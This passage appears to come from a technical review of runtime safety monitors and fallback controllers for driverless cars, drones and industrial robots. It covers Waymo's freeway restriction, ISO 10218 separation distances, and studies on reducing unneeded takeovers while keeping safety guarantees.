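The restriction covers both paid service and driverless testing (*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026). Waymo then stopped using freeways in its other markets too. It had offered freeway rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026). *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars still carry passengers on ordinary streets and that the company plans to keep testing on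 freeways with a trained specialist on board. To return to California freeways, Waymo must show the DMV that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

None of these accounts links the freeway incidents to the changes Waymo made after the blackout, which concerned dark traffic signals.

A fallback can help only if the monitor detects a problem, and the cars that drove into the construction zone evidently did not detect it in time. More assistants would not have helped if the cars never requested help. Waymo's cars were too cautious at dark signals and not cautious enough at roadworks, so a single fleet-wide setting could not have corrected both problems.

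Unneeded stops near roadworks would have delayed some trips, but the missed hazards led to the restriction, which halted all of Waymo's driverless freeway service. A more cautious rule for construction zones might therefore have disrupted less service overall, even if most of its takeovers had been unneeded.

### Simulated tests of a monitor for whole trips

A monitor that checks only for collisions would let a car enter a closed area as long as the car didn't come close to hitting anything. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) presents a monitor that also checks whether the car can still complete its trip properly. In the paper's simulation, a car had to pass required checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and reach its goal before its fuel budget ran out.

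The monitor predicts the effects of the main controller's command several steps ahead. It rejects the command if any predicted step would bring the car too close to a collision or the road edge, take it into a restricted area, or make the trip impossible to finish. The fallback then keeps the car in its lane and slows it down.

Tsai and Hariri deliberately gave the main controller faulty commands, such as skipping a checkpoint or crossing a restricted area. They ran each type of monitor 108 times in varied traffic.

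| Monitor | Trips completed | Runs that entered a restricted area | Takeovers per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 31% | 0 |
| Simplex, checking driving safety only | 44% | 31% | 1.4 |
| Look-ahead, checking driving safety only | 48% | 31% | 2.8 |
| Collision-avoidance method (ORCA) | 40% | 41% | 49.6 |
| Trip rules, checked only at the present moment | 44% | 29% | 30.3 |
| Look-ahead, checking driving safety and trip rules | 73% | 15% | 5.4 |

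The completion rates have a margin of error of about nine percentage points, so only the last monitor clearly improved on having none. It took over far less often than the monitor that checked the same trip rules without looking ahead. That monitor often reacted too late for the car to finish its trip, and then kept taking over anyway.

Looking further ahead also reduced takeovers. With a one-step prediction, the new monitor took over about 17 times per run and the car completed 52% of trips. With four steps, it took over about five times and the car completed 72%. Predictions beyond four steps made little difference. An early correction could prevent many later ones. In the SOTER drone tests, a longer look-ahead made the drone keep further from the walls, so the effect depends on what the monitor is predicting.

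Tsai and Hariri also tested a driving policy trained by machine learning, with 36 runs for each setup. The policy completed 28% of trips on its own and 25% with a Simplex monitor that checked only driving safety. The new monitor raised the completion rate to 75%, with about seven takeovers per run.

Without injected faults, the monitor rejected 8% of safe commands when it predicted four steps ahead. The rate rose to 11% at six steps and fell to 2% at eight. This erratic pattern probably reflects a very small sample, since the reported averages could have come from as few as six runs per setting.

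In all 30 failed trips analysed for the new monitor, the fallback took over but did not prevent the failure. Dense traffic was a factor in 21, and the monitor detected the problem late or not at all in nine. Slowing down in its lane is a weak response when the car needs to change lanes to reach a checkpoint. Tsai and Hariri suggest giving the fallback stronger ways to recover, such as planning a new route.

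These takeover figures don't show how often a real car would need the fallback, because every run in the main comparison contained a deliberate fault. The study is better evidence about design, and suggests that a driverless car needs a monitor that checks for closed roads as well as collisions, and a fallback that can get the car out of trouble after it has slowed down.

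## Results from industrial robots

A robot arm bolted to a factory floor can usually stop where it is without the risks that stopping poses for a car or a drone, so the main loss when a fallback takes over is production. The fallback is normally an engineered stop or a lower speed. Engineers use a formula to calculate the minimum distance between people and a moving robot, and the assumption that a person might walk straight towards it can account for more than half of that distance.

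### Two ways to work without a fence

The traditional safeguard is a fence between the robot and people. Two other safeguards let them share a space. Speed and separation monitoring tracks how far away people are and slows or stops the robot early enough that nobody touches it while it is moving. Power and force limiting allows contact but limits the robot's speed and force so that a collision should not injure anyone.

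According to *On Using Neural Networks to Learn Safety Speed Reduction in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025), safeguards that slow or stop the robot are among the most widely adopted for workspaces shared by people and robots. The slowdowns and stops make it hard to predict a robot's cycle time, the time it takes to complete one round of its task.

*Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) explains that both safeguards limit the robot's speed. Force limiting does this by capping the energy of a collision. A body part with stiffness k that can safely take a force of at most F can absorb an energy of F²/2k. The collision has an energy of ½mv², where v is the robot's speed and m combines the moving mass of the robot arm with the mass of the body part. The robot's top speed is therefore F/√(km). A heavy robot arm has to move more slowly than a light one,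 and a robot that could hit someone's face has to move more slowly than one that can only reach their hands.

### The 2025 edition of ISO 10218

ISO 10218 is the international safety standard for industrial robots. The detailed rules for robots that share a space with people used to be in a separate document, ISO/TS 15066. In February 2025, a new edition of ISO 10218 Part 2, which covers complete robot installations, incorporated most of those rules, according to ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025).

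The new edition does not use the term "collaborative robot", because whether people can work beside a robot depends on the whole application. In ISO's example, a robot carrying a small hot metal bolt can do more harm than one carrying a large box of paper tissues. A firm therefore has to assess the robot together with its tool, load and task.

A firm that claims to follow the standard and uses separation monitoring must calculate the distance as set out in Annex L. The annexes on contact limits and on testing force-limited robots are guidance. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026) notes that the new edition links separation monitoring more explicitly to functional safety, the practice of ensuring that sensors, circuits and software work when people depend on them.

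In the EU, the standard is a voluntary way to meet the requirements of machinery law. National bodies must withdraw conflicting standards by March 2027, according to BSI's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025). The United States has adopted the same rules under the name ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025. ANSI, the American standards institute, reports that Part 2 grew from 72 pages to 223.

### The protective distance

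The protective distance is the smallest gap that lets the robot stop before a person reaches it. *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* gives the ISO/TS 15066 formula as a sum of six terms. A simplified version in *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance* expresses the first three through speeds and times:

distance = w(R + T) + vR + vT/2 + C + Z

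Here w is the person's speed, v is the robot's speed, R is the time the system takes to react and T is the time the robot then takes to stop. C allows for a hand or arm that reaches past the sensors before they detect it. Z combines the errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot. The stopping term uses half the robot's speed because that is its average speed if it slows to a stop at a constant rate.

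Suppose a person walks towards a robot at 1.6 m/s while the robot moves towards them at 1.0 m/s. The system reacts in 0.1 seconds and the robot stops in another 0.3 seconds. Each of the last two columns changes one condition.

| Term | Example | Slower sensor (R = 0.2 s) | Heavier arm (T = 0.6 s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person's approach, w(R + T) | 0.64 m | 0.80 m | 1.12 m |
| Robot's travel during the reaction, vR | 0.10 m | 0.20 m | 0.10 m |
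| Robot's stopping distance, vT/2 | 0.15 m | 0.15 m | 0.30 m |
| Intrusion allowance, C | 0.20 m | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| Position uncertainties, Z | 0.10 m | 0.10 m | 0.10 m |
| Total | 1.19 m | 1.45 m | 1.82 m |

The robot travels only 0.25 of the 1.19 metres. The person's approach makes up 0.64 metres, because the formula assumes that they keep walking until the robot has stopped. The robot therefore has to slow down or stop for someone who works at a bench one metre away all day, even if they never approach it.

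The slower sensor adds 0.26 metres because the person and the robot together close the gap at 2.6 m/s. The heavier arm adds 0.63 metres, mostly because the person walks further before it stops. The formula assumes the robot does not speed up before it reacts, so engineers should enter the highest speed it could reach in that time.

A small, slow arm needs much less room. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) uses an arm that moves at 0.3 m/s and stops in 0.15 seconds. With the paper's other figures, the required distance works out to about 0.35 metres, but this assumes that people approach at only 0.8 m/s. The standard for positioning safeguards prescribes 1.6 m/s for walking and 2.0 m/s for a reaching hand or arm, according to *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026). At 1.6 m/s, the arm would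 need 0.53 metres.

*Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* points out that the reaction time must again be the worst case, including the effects of hardware faults. The required distance between a person and the robot can also change after installation. In a worked example in *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026), a robot initially needs about 1.90 metres. Weaker brakes add 0.70 metres, a reaction 60 milliseconds slower adds 0.16, and less certain sensing adds 0.10. A person standing two metres away is just far enough from the robot at first, but 0.86 metres too close after these changes.

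#### Fixed and dynamic zones

A fixed zone uses the distance for the robot's top speed all the time. Dynamic monitoring recalculates the distance as the robot and the people move, or turns the formula round to find the fastest safe speed at the present distance S:

v = √(w² + (aR)² + 2a(S − C − Z)) − aR − w

where a is the rate at which the robot brakes. The robot in the example needs 1.19 metres at full speed, 0.79 at half speed and 0.46 just before it stops. A worker 0.8 metres away would therefore halt the robot under a fixed zone, but with dynamic monitoring it could carry on at half speed.

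### Lost time on a motor production line

*Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (Kim, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared fixed and dynamic zones on the same factory work. The researchers work for Neuromeka, a South Korean robot maker, and ran the test in its plant. A two-armed robot inserted and soldered three cables in each electric motor, using machine learning for the parts of the job that varied. No fence surrounded the robot, and workers came every 12 to 15 minutes to load parts and collect finished motors.

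The team recorded the robot's movements and a laser scanner's view of the area while the robot made 10 motors with workers present. They replayed the recording to estimate how much time each safeguard would have added, compared with a robot that never slowed or stopped for people. The last column shows the extra time as lost output.

| Safeguard | Extra production time | Output lost |
|---|---|---|
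| Neural-network monitor that slows the robot when someone is near and stops it when they reach into the work area | 9% | 8% |
| Dynamic stop zones around each section of the arms | 11% | 10% |
| Fixed zone that stops the robot when anything comes within 0.2 m of the table | 23% | 19% |

Dynamic zones lose about half as much production time as the fixed zone. The exact percentages are less certain, because 10 motors take about half an hour, and workers would normally visit only two or three times in that period. The workers were also recorded, so they could not react to extra stops. Kim and colleagues did not report the number of stops.

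The factory run supports the 9% estimate. The robot made 108 motors in 5 hours and 10 minutes, or one every 172 seconds, which is 8% longer than the 159 seconds it took when nothing interrupted it. The interruptions total about 24 minutes, or roughly a minute per visit.

The fixed zone in this comparison was fairly small. The team set it at 0.2 metres to cover the protective distance they had calculated for their own robot. A faster or heavier arm would need a wider zone, which people would enter more often.

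#### How safe the slower robot is

The neural-network monitor saves time partly by letting the robot keep moving at 70% speed while people are near. To check whether a collision at that speed could hurt someone, Kim and colleagues calculated its peak energy. The result was 0.295 joules, below the limits they used for a hand (0.49) and the chest (1.60) but well above the limit for the face (0.11). They considered contact with the face unlikely because the arms work below 1.2 metres, although a worker might bend down.

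Protecting the face as well would mean slowing the robot to about 43% of normal speed instead of 70%. The calculation also covers only blunt contact, but one of the arms holds a soldering iron. ISO asks firms to assess the whole application to catch hazards like this.

The monitor is a research prototype without safety certification, so a factory could not replace a certified scanner with it and expect to lose only 9%. The team first tried simpler detection rules, but these gave many false alarms in the cluttered workspace.

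#### Compared with doing the job by hand

The robot took longer to solder each motor than an experienced worker, who needed 141 seconds. But one worker had been soldering, running another machine and testing finished motors in turn, and the three jobs together took 319 seconds per motor. With the robot soldering, all three could go on at once. Even with the fixed zone, the robot would have needed about 196 seconds per motor, still well below 319, so the safeguard reduced the gain from automation but did not come close to cancelling it.

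### Two factories that tested smaller zones

Outside researchers have also collected data in working factories. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues, 2026) describes tests at two companies in robot cells, the areas where a robot and its equipment work. A laser scanner in each cell slowed the robot when someone entered an outer zone and stopped it when they entered an inner one.

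The team, from the German research institute Fraunhofer IPA, mounted a camera in each cell and tracked people over several shifts. Workers spent most of their time in a small area in front of the robot's workpiece and rarely entered much of the rest of the zone. Some of the people who triggered stops were only passing through.

The researchers' software replays the recorded paths against several zone sizes. For each size, it counts the stops and adds any time lost because of a lower speed limit. It then recommends the size with the least lost time, and a safety engineer decides whether to adopt it.

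In one cell, the method reduced the stopping distance from 1.744 to 1.435 metres. Productivity rose by an average of 9% across the two cells. If the new zones caused all of that rise, output with the old zones was about 8% lower than with the new ones. Bajrami and colleagues could publish only combined results because of confidentiality agreements, and they did not report the number of stops. They describe the figures as indicative.

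A smaller zone does not always raise output, because the robot must then move more slowly or brake harder. For the robot in the worked example, the same reduction would lower the top speed from about 1.6 to 1.3 m/s. The lower speed is worthwhile only if people often trigger stops in the part of the zone that the firm removes. Large robots often can't brake harder, because doing so could strain the drive or damage the load.

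Bajrami and colleagues contrast their result with a 2022 study by Scalera and colleagues, who adjusted the zones continually using a detailed model of the robot. Their method cut total task time by up to 26.5% compared with another dynamic method, and by up to 60.8% compared with a fixed zone. Researchers typically test such methods in simulation or with a single arm in a laboratory, and assume that the system always knows where the person is.

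On Neuromeka's motor line, replacing the fixed zone with dynamic ones would have cut total time by only about 10%. One likely reason is that workers there were seldom near the robot. A fixed stop zone reduces output in proportion to the time people spend inside it, so even a zone that is much too large reduces output little if people rarely enter it. A firm should measure how often people enter its own cell before relying on a laboratory percentage.

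### Mobile robots with a learned controller

Part 2 of ISO 10218 does not cover the movement of robots on mobile platforms. Some researchers have given such robots a Simplex design with a learned main controller.

*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* tested a simulated delivery robot that had to stay within one metre of its planned path. The fallback steered towards a point one metre ahead on the path and never exceeded 0.5 m/s. Each controller completed 30 runs on a square track with sharp corners and 30 on a gently curved one.

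| | Learned controller alone | Fallback alone | Both, with switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square track: average speed | 0.730 m/s | 0.490 m/s | 0.492 m/s |
| Square track: furthest from path | 1.38 m | 0.54 m | 0.71 m |
| Curved track: average speed | 0.544 m/s | 0.498 m/s | 0.543 m/s |
| Curved track: furthest from path | 0.23 m | 0.20 m | 0.19 m |

On the square track, switching kept the robot within the limit but made it a third slower than the learned controller alone, eliminating 99% of that controller's speed advantage over the fallback. The paper contains no takeover counts, but the robot was nearly as slow with switching as with the fallback alone, which suggests that the fallback was in control for most of each run. On the curved track, the fallback apparently never took over.

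One cause was the dwell time, the minimum period that the fallback kept control after each takeover. This was 12.45 seconds, the longest recovery in the team's simulations. In that time the robot could travel about six metres at the fallback's top speed. The straight sections were only 7.5 to 10 metres long, so the robot was close to the next corner by the time the learned controller could take over again.

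The design also lacked a proof. The team estimated the recoverable set from about 1.2 million simulated recoveries, which suggested that the robot would never stray more than 0.68 metres from the path. It strayed 0.71 metres on the square track, and 0.94 metres when the researchers used a deliberately undertrained main controller. The simulations had not included corners as sharp as those on the square track. The robot stayed within the one-metre limit only because the limit left some room for error.

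An operator might not need the learned controller. On the square track, a conventional method called Regulated Pure Pursuit was faster than the learned controller, averaging 0.949 m/s, and stayed within the limit without any fallback, straying at most 0.73 metres. The fallback was a simpler, related method, so a better fallback might have removed much of the loss.

Nesti and colleagues tested their rover in a real corridor about 20 metres long. As the rover neared an obstacle, its safeguard limited the speed to 1.5 m/s, then to 1 m/s, and finally stopped the rover and kept it stopped until a person acknowledged the stop. In a normal sample run the safeguard never acted, because the learned controller could not command more than 1 m/s. When the team threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the safeguard issued a stop command within 100 milliseconds. These were demonstrations and did not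 measure how often the safeguard would take over in ordinary use.

The corridor was only about two metres wide, and the team kept the side zones small because larger ones would have caused many false stops. They considered this safe partly because the learned controller was limited to 1 m/s. The side protection therefore depended on that controller, which the design was supposed to treat as untrustworthy. When the researchers simulated an attack that doubled the controller's speed, the rover swerved more but still finished without a collision. One successful run is weak evidence that the side zones are wide enough at that speed.

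### Whether firms keep robots fenced or slow

Firms are installing robots without fences despite the lost time. Fraunhofer IPA's *Robot Safety in Industry 4.0* (2025) surveyed and interviewed 203 experts across Europe in winter 2024. Of those who answered the question, 71% were deploying or piloting stationary robots designed to work beside people. The respondents work with robots, so the share among all factories is probably lower.

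Among respondents with experience of risk assessment, 53% called current safety technology inadequate for robots without fences, and poor economics was one of the reasons. Respondents also named cycle time as a challenge. More than one in five asked for sensors that can tell people from objects, which would keep robots from stopping for a passing cart. Interviewees said that safety compliance can take over 20% of the engineering effort for robots without fences at large companies. Cycle-time experiments don't include this effort.

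In a separate German survey that Bajrami and colleagues cite, 75% of firms that install robots said that safety standards limit what robots working beside people can achieve. They named ISO/TS 15066 most often.

*Flexible sensor concept and an integrated collision sensing for efficient human-robot collaboration* reports that more than 95% of robots installed between 2017 and 2019 were traditional industrial robots. This figure and those above don't show how many firms keep a fence because the alternative would be too slow. The 95% figure is old, firms may have chosen such robots for their reach and strength, and a traditional robot can also work without a fence if it has suitable sensors.

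There is better evidence that firms keep a cautious setting once they have it. Bajrami and colleagues could recruit only two companies, partly because of concerns about data protection. Both were reluctant to alter a safety design that had passed its acceptance tests, since any change requires a new risk assessment. In the German survey, only 32% of respondents thought it worthwhile to use data to reassess a robot cell already in operation. These findings concern official changes to a safeguard, not the bypassing covered by surveys of disabled machine guards. If the new assessment costs more than the extra output is worth, a firm has good reason to leave an oversized zone in place for years.

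## Lowering the cost while keeping the guarantee

If a safeguard reduces output too much, engineers can often recover some of it by removing unnecessary caution without weakening the protection. They would usually start with the rule for when the fallback returns control, which is easy to change and cannot weaken the safety proof, and move on to more difficult changes if that isn't enough.

### Handing control back

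In the original Simplex design, the main controller stayed off after a takeover until a person switched it on again, so one takeover could slow the rest of the job. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) describes two rules for returning control automatically. Under the first, the system simulates the main controller for a number of steps and returns control if no new takeover would occur in that time. Under the second, it returns control once the machine is a set distance from the point where the fallback would take over.

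The simulated rover used the distance rule. It needs 0.2 metres to stop from its top speed of 0.8 m/s, and it must stay at least 0.21 metres from obstacles. At top speed, the fallback therefore takes over if an obstacle would be less than 0.41 metres away at the next check. It returns control once the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away. The extra 0.4 metres, which the rover covers in half a second at top speed, prevents control from switching back and forth. Engineers can tune this extra distance freely because the monitor checks every command again as soon as the main controller is back in charge.

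#### Retraining during a takeover

Phan and colleagues also use the takeover to improve the main controller, a neural network. While the fallback drives, the network keeps proposing commands, which the rover does not carry out. The software simulates each command for one step, scores it with a large penalty if the command would have caused a takeover, and adjusts the network accordingly.

The team ran 10,000 trips. The fallback took over in 456 of them, and those trips produced about 71,000 adjustments. The team then tested the network without the fallback on 1,000 trips, ending any trip when the fallback would have stepped in.

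| Per 1,000 test trips | Before retraining | After 20,000 adjustments | After 50,000 | After 71,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would have caused a takeover | 100 | 79 | 43 | 8 |
| Ran out of time | 35 | 49 | 50 | 22 |
| Reached the target | 865 | 872 | 907 | 970 |

At first, more trips ran out of time, so an engineer who stopped early would have had fewer takeovers but more delays. Three million more steps of ordinary training helped less than the 71,000 adjustments. However, the obstacles stayed in the same places throughout, so takeovers might not fall as much in a new building.

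How the network is trained on its mistakes affects whether it keeps making them. In a separate test with a balancing pendulum, the researchers replaced each dangerous command with a safe one and trained the network only on the replacement. The network then gave a dangerous command in all 1,000 test runs. When they trained it on its own dangerous commands, with a penalty attached, it gave none.

#### Planning the hand-back

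*Dynamic Simplex* (Luo, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2023) treats switching to the fallback differently from switching back, because only the first is urgent. The main controller drove a simulated car from camera images, and the fallback was the simulator's own autopilot. The monitor uses a quick estimate of each controller's speed and collision risk to decide whether the fallback should take over. Before handing control back, it simulates hundreds of possible futures over the next three stretches of road, varying the weather, traffic and camera faults. It also penalizes frequent switching and never hands control back at a junction or roundabout or during a lane change.

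The table gives the median travel time in seconds over 30 runs on each track.

| | Track 1 | Track 2 | Track 3 | Track 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main controller alone | Never finished | 92 | 291 | 85 |
| Fallback alone | 253 | Never finished | 607 | 186 |
| No hand-back after a takeover | 251 | Never finished | 565 | 146 |
| Hand-back on a quick estimate | 129 | 108 | 427 | 117 |
| Planned hand-back | 152 | 111 | 362 | 106 |

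On tracks 3 and 4, where either controller could finish alone, the car lost a little over a fifth of the main controller's time advantage with planned hand-backs. Without any hand-back, it lost 87% on track 3 and 60% on track 4. Planning also cut the number of hand-backs by a third to a half compared with the quick estimate.

Planning helped most when the centre camera failed permanently. The car failed to finish 33 of 120 runs with the quick estimate, but only 6 with planning. The quick estimate did worse because the monitor kept returning control to a controller with degraded camera input.

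The planner took 0.38 seconds per decision even with 100 simulated futures, fewer than the 500 the researchers normally used. That would be too slow for a takeover, but handing control back late only wastes time.

As tested, Dynamic Simplex had no safety guarantee. The autopilot failed every run on track 2, and the takeover decision relied on a neural network trained on 164 hours of simulated driving. Luo and colleagues note that engineers can add a formal check to the takeover decision. Someone who needs a proof should add that check, use a verified fallback, and take only the planned hand-back from Dynamic Simplex.

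### Proving more of the recoverable set

A better hand-back rule shortens takeovers but does not prevent unneeded ones. Many of those happen because the monitor works with a proved region much smaller than the true recoverable set. Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025), in *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*, enlarge that region while the machine runs, a method they call proofs on demand:

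1. The monitor predicts where the main controller's command would take the machine by the next check. If the whole prediction lies in the proved region, it allows the command.
2. If not, the software takes the predicted states, widens them a little, and calculates where the fallback would take the machine from there.
3. If every path leads back into the proved region, or settles into a safe loop of its own, the software adds the new states to the region and the main controller stays in charge.
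4. If any path could reach a forbidden state, or the calculation runs out of steps, the fallback takes over.

The guarantee survives because the software adds a state only after proving that the fallback can keep the machine safe from there.

In the paper's example, a quantity must stay between −3 and 8, but the proof made in advance covers only −1 to 2. When the main controller tries to move the value to 4, the software proves that the fallback can recover from there and extends the proved region to include 4. At 6 the proof fails because a flaw in the fallback would let the value keep rising. The software then looks for a short series of commands that leads back to the proved region, finds that two "down" commands are enough, and adds them to the fallback. After one more repair, the proved region reaches the actual limit of 8.

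#### Results on a simulated racetrack

Maderbacher and colleagues tested the method with a simulated racing car whose fallback steers to the middle of the track and stops. They started without any proved region and ran 15,000 control cycles, about seven and a half laps. How much the software widened the predicted states made a large difference:

| Widening | Successful proofs | Takeovers | Share of new situations resolved by a proof |
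|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2,945 | 123 | 96% |
| 0.5 | 1,329 | 142 | 90% |
| 0.75 | 1,133 | 189 | 86% |
| 1.0 | 803 | 268 | 75% |

Wider states let each proof cover more cases but make it more likely to fail. The shares in the last column make the method look better than it would in a real system, which would start with a region that engineers had already proved safe. In other runs that did start with such a region, the first lap needed many proofs and later laps needed about 40 each.

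A second simulation, of two connected water tanks, shows that the remedy cannot remove takeovers that are needed for safety. One main controller kept adding too much water. The software soon finished its proofs, but the fallback still had to close the valve repeatedly to prevent an overflow.

#### What proofs on demand require

On a desktop computer, calculating the first region took about 20 minutes, testing a command took about 10 milliseconds, and each new proof took just under a second, which is too long for a fast machine to wait. The researchers suggest letting the fallback take over the first time and finishing the proof in the background, so that the same situation doesn't cause a takeover on the next lap. Repairing the fallback took far longer, 4 hours for ten laps of one track and 18 hours for the other, so it should be done in a simulator before the machine goes into service.

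The method also needs a mathematical model of the machine, and the proofs hold for the real machine only as far as the model matches it. The racing car's model let the car change speed instantly and face only 36 directions, so a proof based on such a model would not guarantee a real car's safety at racing speed.

### Choosing when to switch

Even with a perfect recoverable set, a monitor can step in too early if it considers only an immediate takeover. This is the problem of "safety evaluation on backup", described earlier with the car whose escape lane was briefly blocked. The three filters that Kim and colleagues compared in that review handle it differently:

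- **Backup barrier functions** predict the fallback's path from the present moment and measure its smallest safety margin. The filter then finds the command closest to the main controller's that does not use up this margin too quickly. The fallback itself never drives. The F-16's blended filter is a cheaper relative of this method.
- **Model predictive shielding** simulates the main controller for one check interval, followed by the fallback. If that combined path is safe and ends somewhere the machine can stay safe, the main controller keeps control. Otherwise the fallback takes over.
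- **Gatekeeper** runs the same simulation for many possible handover times and keeps the latest one that works. The fallback takes over only if none of them does.

Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper accepts the main controller's command wherever model predictive shielding would, because the handover times gatekeeper tries include the next check. They also prove that gatekeeper accepts the command wherever backup barrier functions would, except in some borderline states.

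The corridor test, in which a robot had to get past a sweeping obstacle, shows how much the choice can matter.

| | Backup barrier functions | Model predictive shielding | Gatekeeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time with main controller's command unchanged | 28.8% | 55.3% | 87.5% |
| Robot reached its goal | No | No | Yes |
| Computing time per check | 10.3 ms | 1.3 ms | 10.9 ms, or 1.3 ms in parallel |

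With Gatekeeper, the robot waited in the recess for the obstacle to pass, then left as soon as Gatekeeper found a later handover that would be safe. Running the simulations in parallel removed the extra computing time without changing the robot's behaviour. The percentages are averages over only five simulated trials, so they are less reliable than the ranking.

Gatekeeper's guarantee depends on the main controller behaving as the simulation predicted until the handover, because taking over before then may be unsafe, as it was for the car on the motorway. SOTER's rule does not need this assumption, since its proof covers any behaviour by the main controller.

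The monitor needs a copy of the main controller that it can run ahead of time. This is practical for a controller that follows a planned route but much harder for one that steers from camera images, because the monitor would have to predict the images too. With a very short look-ahead, gatekeeper can behave almost exactly like model predictive shielding.

### Offering several fallbacks

Handing over later doesn't help if the fallback's escape maneuver is wrong for the situation. A hospital robot that stops in a narrow corridor can block a stretcher, and a car that can only brake may slide into an obstacle on ice. *Policy Library CBF* (Kim, Okamoto and colleagues, 2026) gives the filter a list of possible escapes, such as braking, turning either way, or entering a nearby room.

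At each step, the filter simulates a few seconds of every escape and of the main controller's own path, and discards any that would break a safety limit. For each remaining path, it calculates which commands would preserve the safety margin. It selects the path that leaves the widest range of commands, then changes the main controller's command as little as necessary to fit that range. Including the main controller's path reduces unneeded corrections when that path is clear and the escapes are not.

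The researchers compared this method with filters that had a single fallback. They also tested a version that had the same list of escapes but always chose the smallest immediate change to the command. Each figure in the table is the share of 100 simulated runs that failed.

| Test | Library, widest range of commands | Best filter with one fallback | Library, smallest immediate change |
|---|---|---|---|
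| Robot in a hospital corridor with stretchers | 14% | 86% | 99% |
| Car meeting obstacles on black ice | 0% | 14% | 34% |
| Drone in a crowded warehouse | 0% | 68% | 82% |
| Drone among 48 moving obstacles | 0% | 1% | 16% |

The last column shows that a filter that keeps each correction as small as possible to limit the loss of performance can cause more failures than one that corrects earlier and more firmly. In the hospital, the smallest change was usually to let the robot continue down the corridor, until it no longer had time to reach a room.

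Adding escape options also takes little extra computing time. In the warehouse, going from 4 escape directions to 64 cut failures from 8% to none and raised computing time from 13 to 23 milliseconds per step. On a real drone's onboard computer, a list of 20 options took about 32 milliseconds.

#### A guarantee for a few seconds

The simulation checks only that an escape is safe for the next few seconds (7.2 in the hospital and 0.75 in the last drone test), so the machine may have no safe escape afterwards. Kim and colleagues' guarantee lasts beyond that period only if every option on the list is a verified fallback that ends somewhere the machine can stay safe, and if neither the machine's behaviour nor the hazards change unexpectedly. The main controller's path will rarely qualify, so adding it to the list generally limits the guarantee to the simulated period.

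The researchers deliberately changed the conditions so that fallbacks valid at the start might no longer work, so the tests also measured something other than excess caution. In the hospital, the single fallback was to retreat along the route at up to 2.85 m/s, slower than the stretchers approaching at 3.0 m/s. The results are good evidence for having several fallbacks when conditions change, but they don't include how often the filter intervened, so they can't show how much time a library of fallbacks would save in ordinary operation.

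### Computing the best switching rule

All the methods so far improve a switching rule that engineers designed. In *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023) instead search for the rule that uses the main controller as much as safety allows.

Staying inside the recoverable set is provably safe, but it can rule out other safe actions. Suppose a drone's main controller always flies cleanly through a narrow gap, but the fallback would hit the side if it took over halfway. A monitor that requires a safe takeover to be possible at every moment will never let the drone enter the gap, even though the main controller would fly through safely.

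#### How the penalty makes the best rule safe

The search uses reinforcement learning, which tries out many switching rules and favours those with the highest total reward. The monitor earns a reward for each step under the main controller and a penalty for reaching an unsafe state. Miller and colleagues calculated how large the penalty must be:

penalty = r / (γⁿ(1 − γ))

Here r is the largest reward for one step, n is the number of states the machine can be in, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The rewards can add up to at most r/(1 − γ). If a fixed rule ever leads to an unsafe state, it does so within n steps, and the penalty is large enough to exceed that maximum even after n steps of discounting. An unsafe rule therefore has a negative score. A safe rule scores zero or more, so if the best rule's score is not negative, that rule is safe.

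A realistic machine has so many states that the penalty would be too large for a computer to handle, so the researchers replaced n with the length of a training run, usually 400 steps. With their γ of 0.995, the penalty is about 1,485, compared with a maximum total reward of 200. The argument then covers only accidents within 400 steps.

#### Learned rules compared with looking ahead

The next table shows the average share of time the main controller was in charge across 100 simulated runs. The baseline is a monitor that calculates which states the machine could reach.

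| Task | Learned rule | Look-ahead rule |
|---|---|---|
| Car following another car | 65% | 20% |
| Vehicle following a turning leader | 57% | 7% |
| The same, with an obstacle | 53% | 78% |
| Aircraft following a leader among buildings | 89% | 48% |
| Four vehicles following a leader | 47% | 54% |

The learned rule did worse in two tasks, so training had not found the best rule there. This also matters for safety, because the proof applies only to the best rule. The evidence for the trained network is 100 runs of each task without an accident, which is still compatible with an accident rate of up to about 3%. The look-ahead rule is not a proved benchmark either, because it used the recoverable set only in the car-following task. In the other tasks, it checked only for collisions and could have acted too late.

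The study also shows that keeping the main controller in charge is not always the right aim, so engineers should reward the task itself. When the researchers rewarded the following car for staying in position rather than for using the main controller, the monitor used that controller only 6% of the time, and the car followed slightly more closely.

The trained network takes under 4 milliseconds per decision in the aircraft task, compared with almost 200 for the look-ahead rule. A cautious design lets the network choose within a proved recoverable set. This keeps the guarantee but gives up opportunities like the narrow gap.

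### Telling an improvement from loosening

Like raising a threshold, all these remedies let the main controller act in situations where the fallback used to take over. To tell whether a change is an improvement or just loosens the guarantee, engineers can write down which assumption changed and what evidence supports the new one. The change is an improvement if the old assumptions still cover the newly allowed situations, or if good evidence supports the new assumption. It loosens the guarantee if nobody can name the assumption, or if the only evidence is that nothing has gone wrong so far.

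| Change | Assumption that changed | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Return control sooner after a takeover | None, because the monitor still checks every command | The existing proof |
| Add states to the proved region | None | A new proof for each addition |
| Use gatekeeper with a 6-second look-ahead | The main controller and other traffic will follow the prediction for 6 seconds | Records comparing predicted with actual paths |
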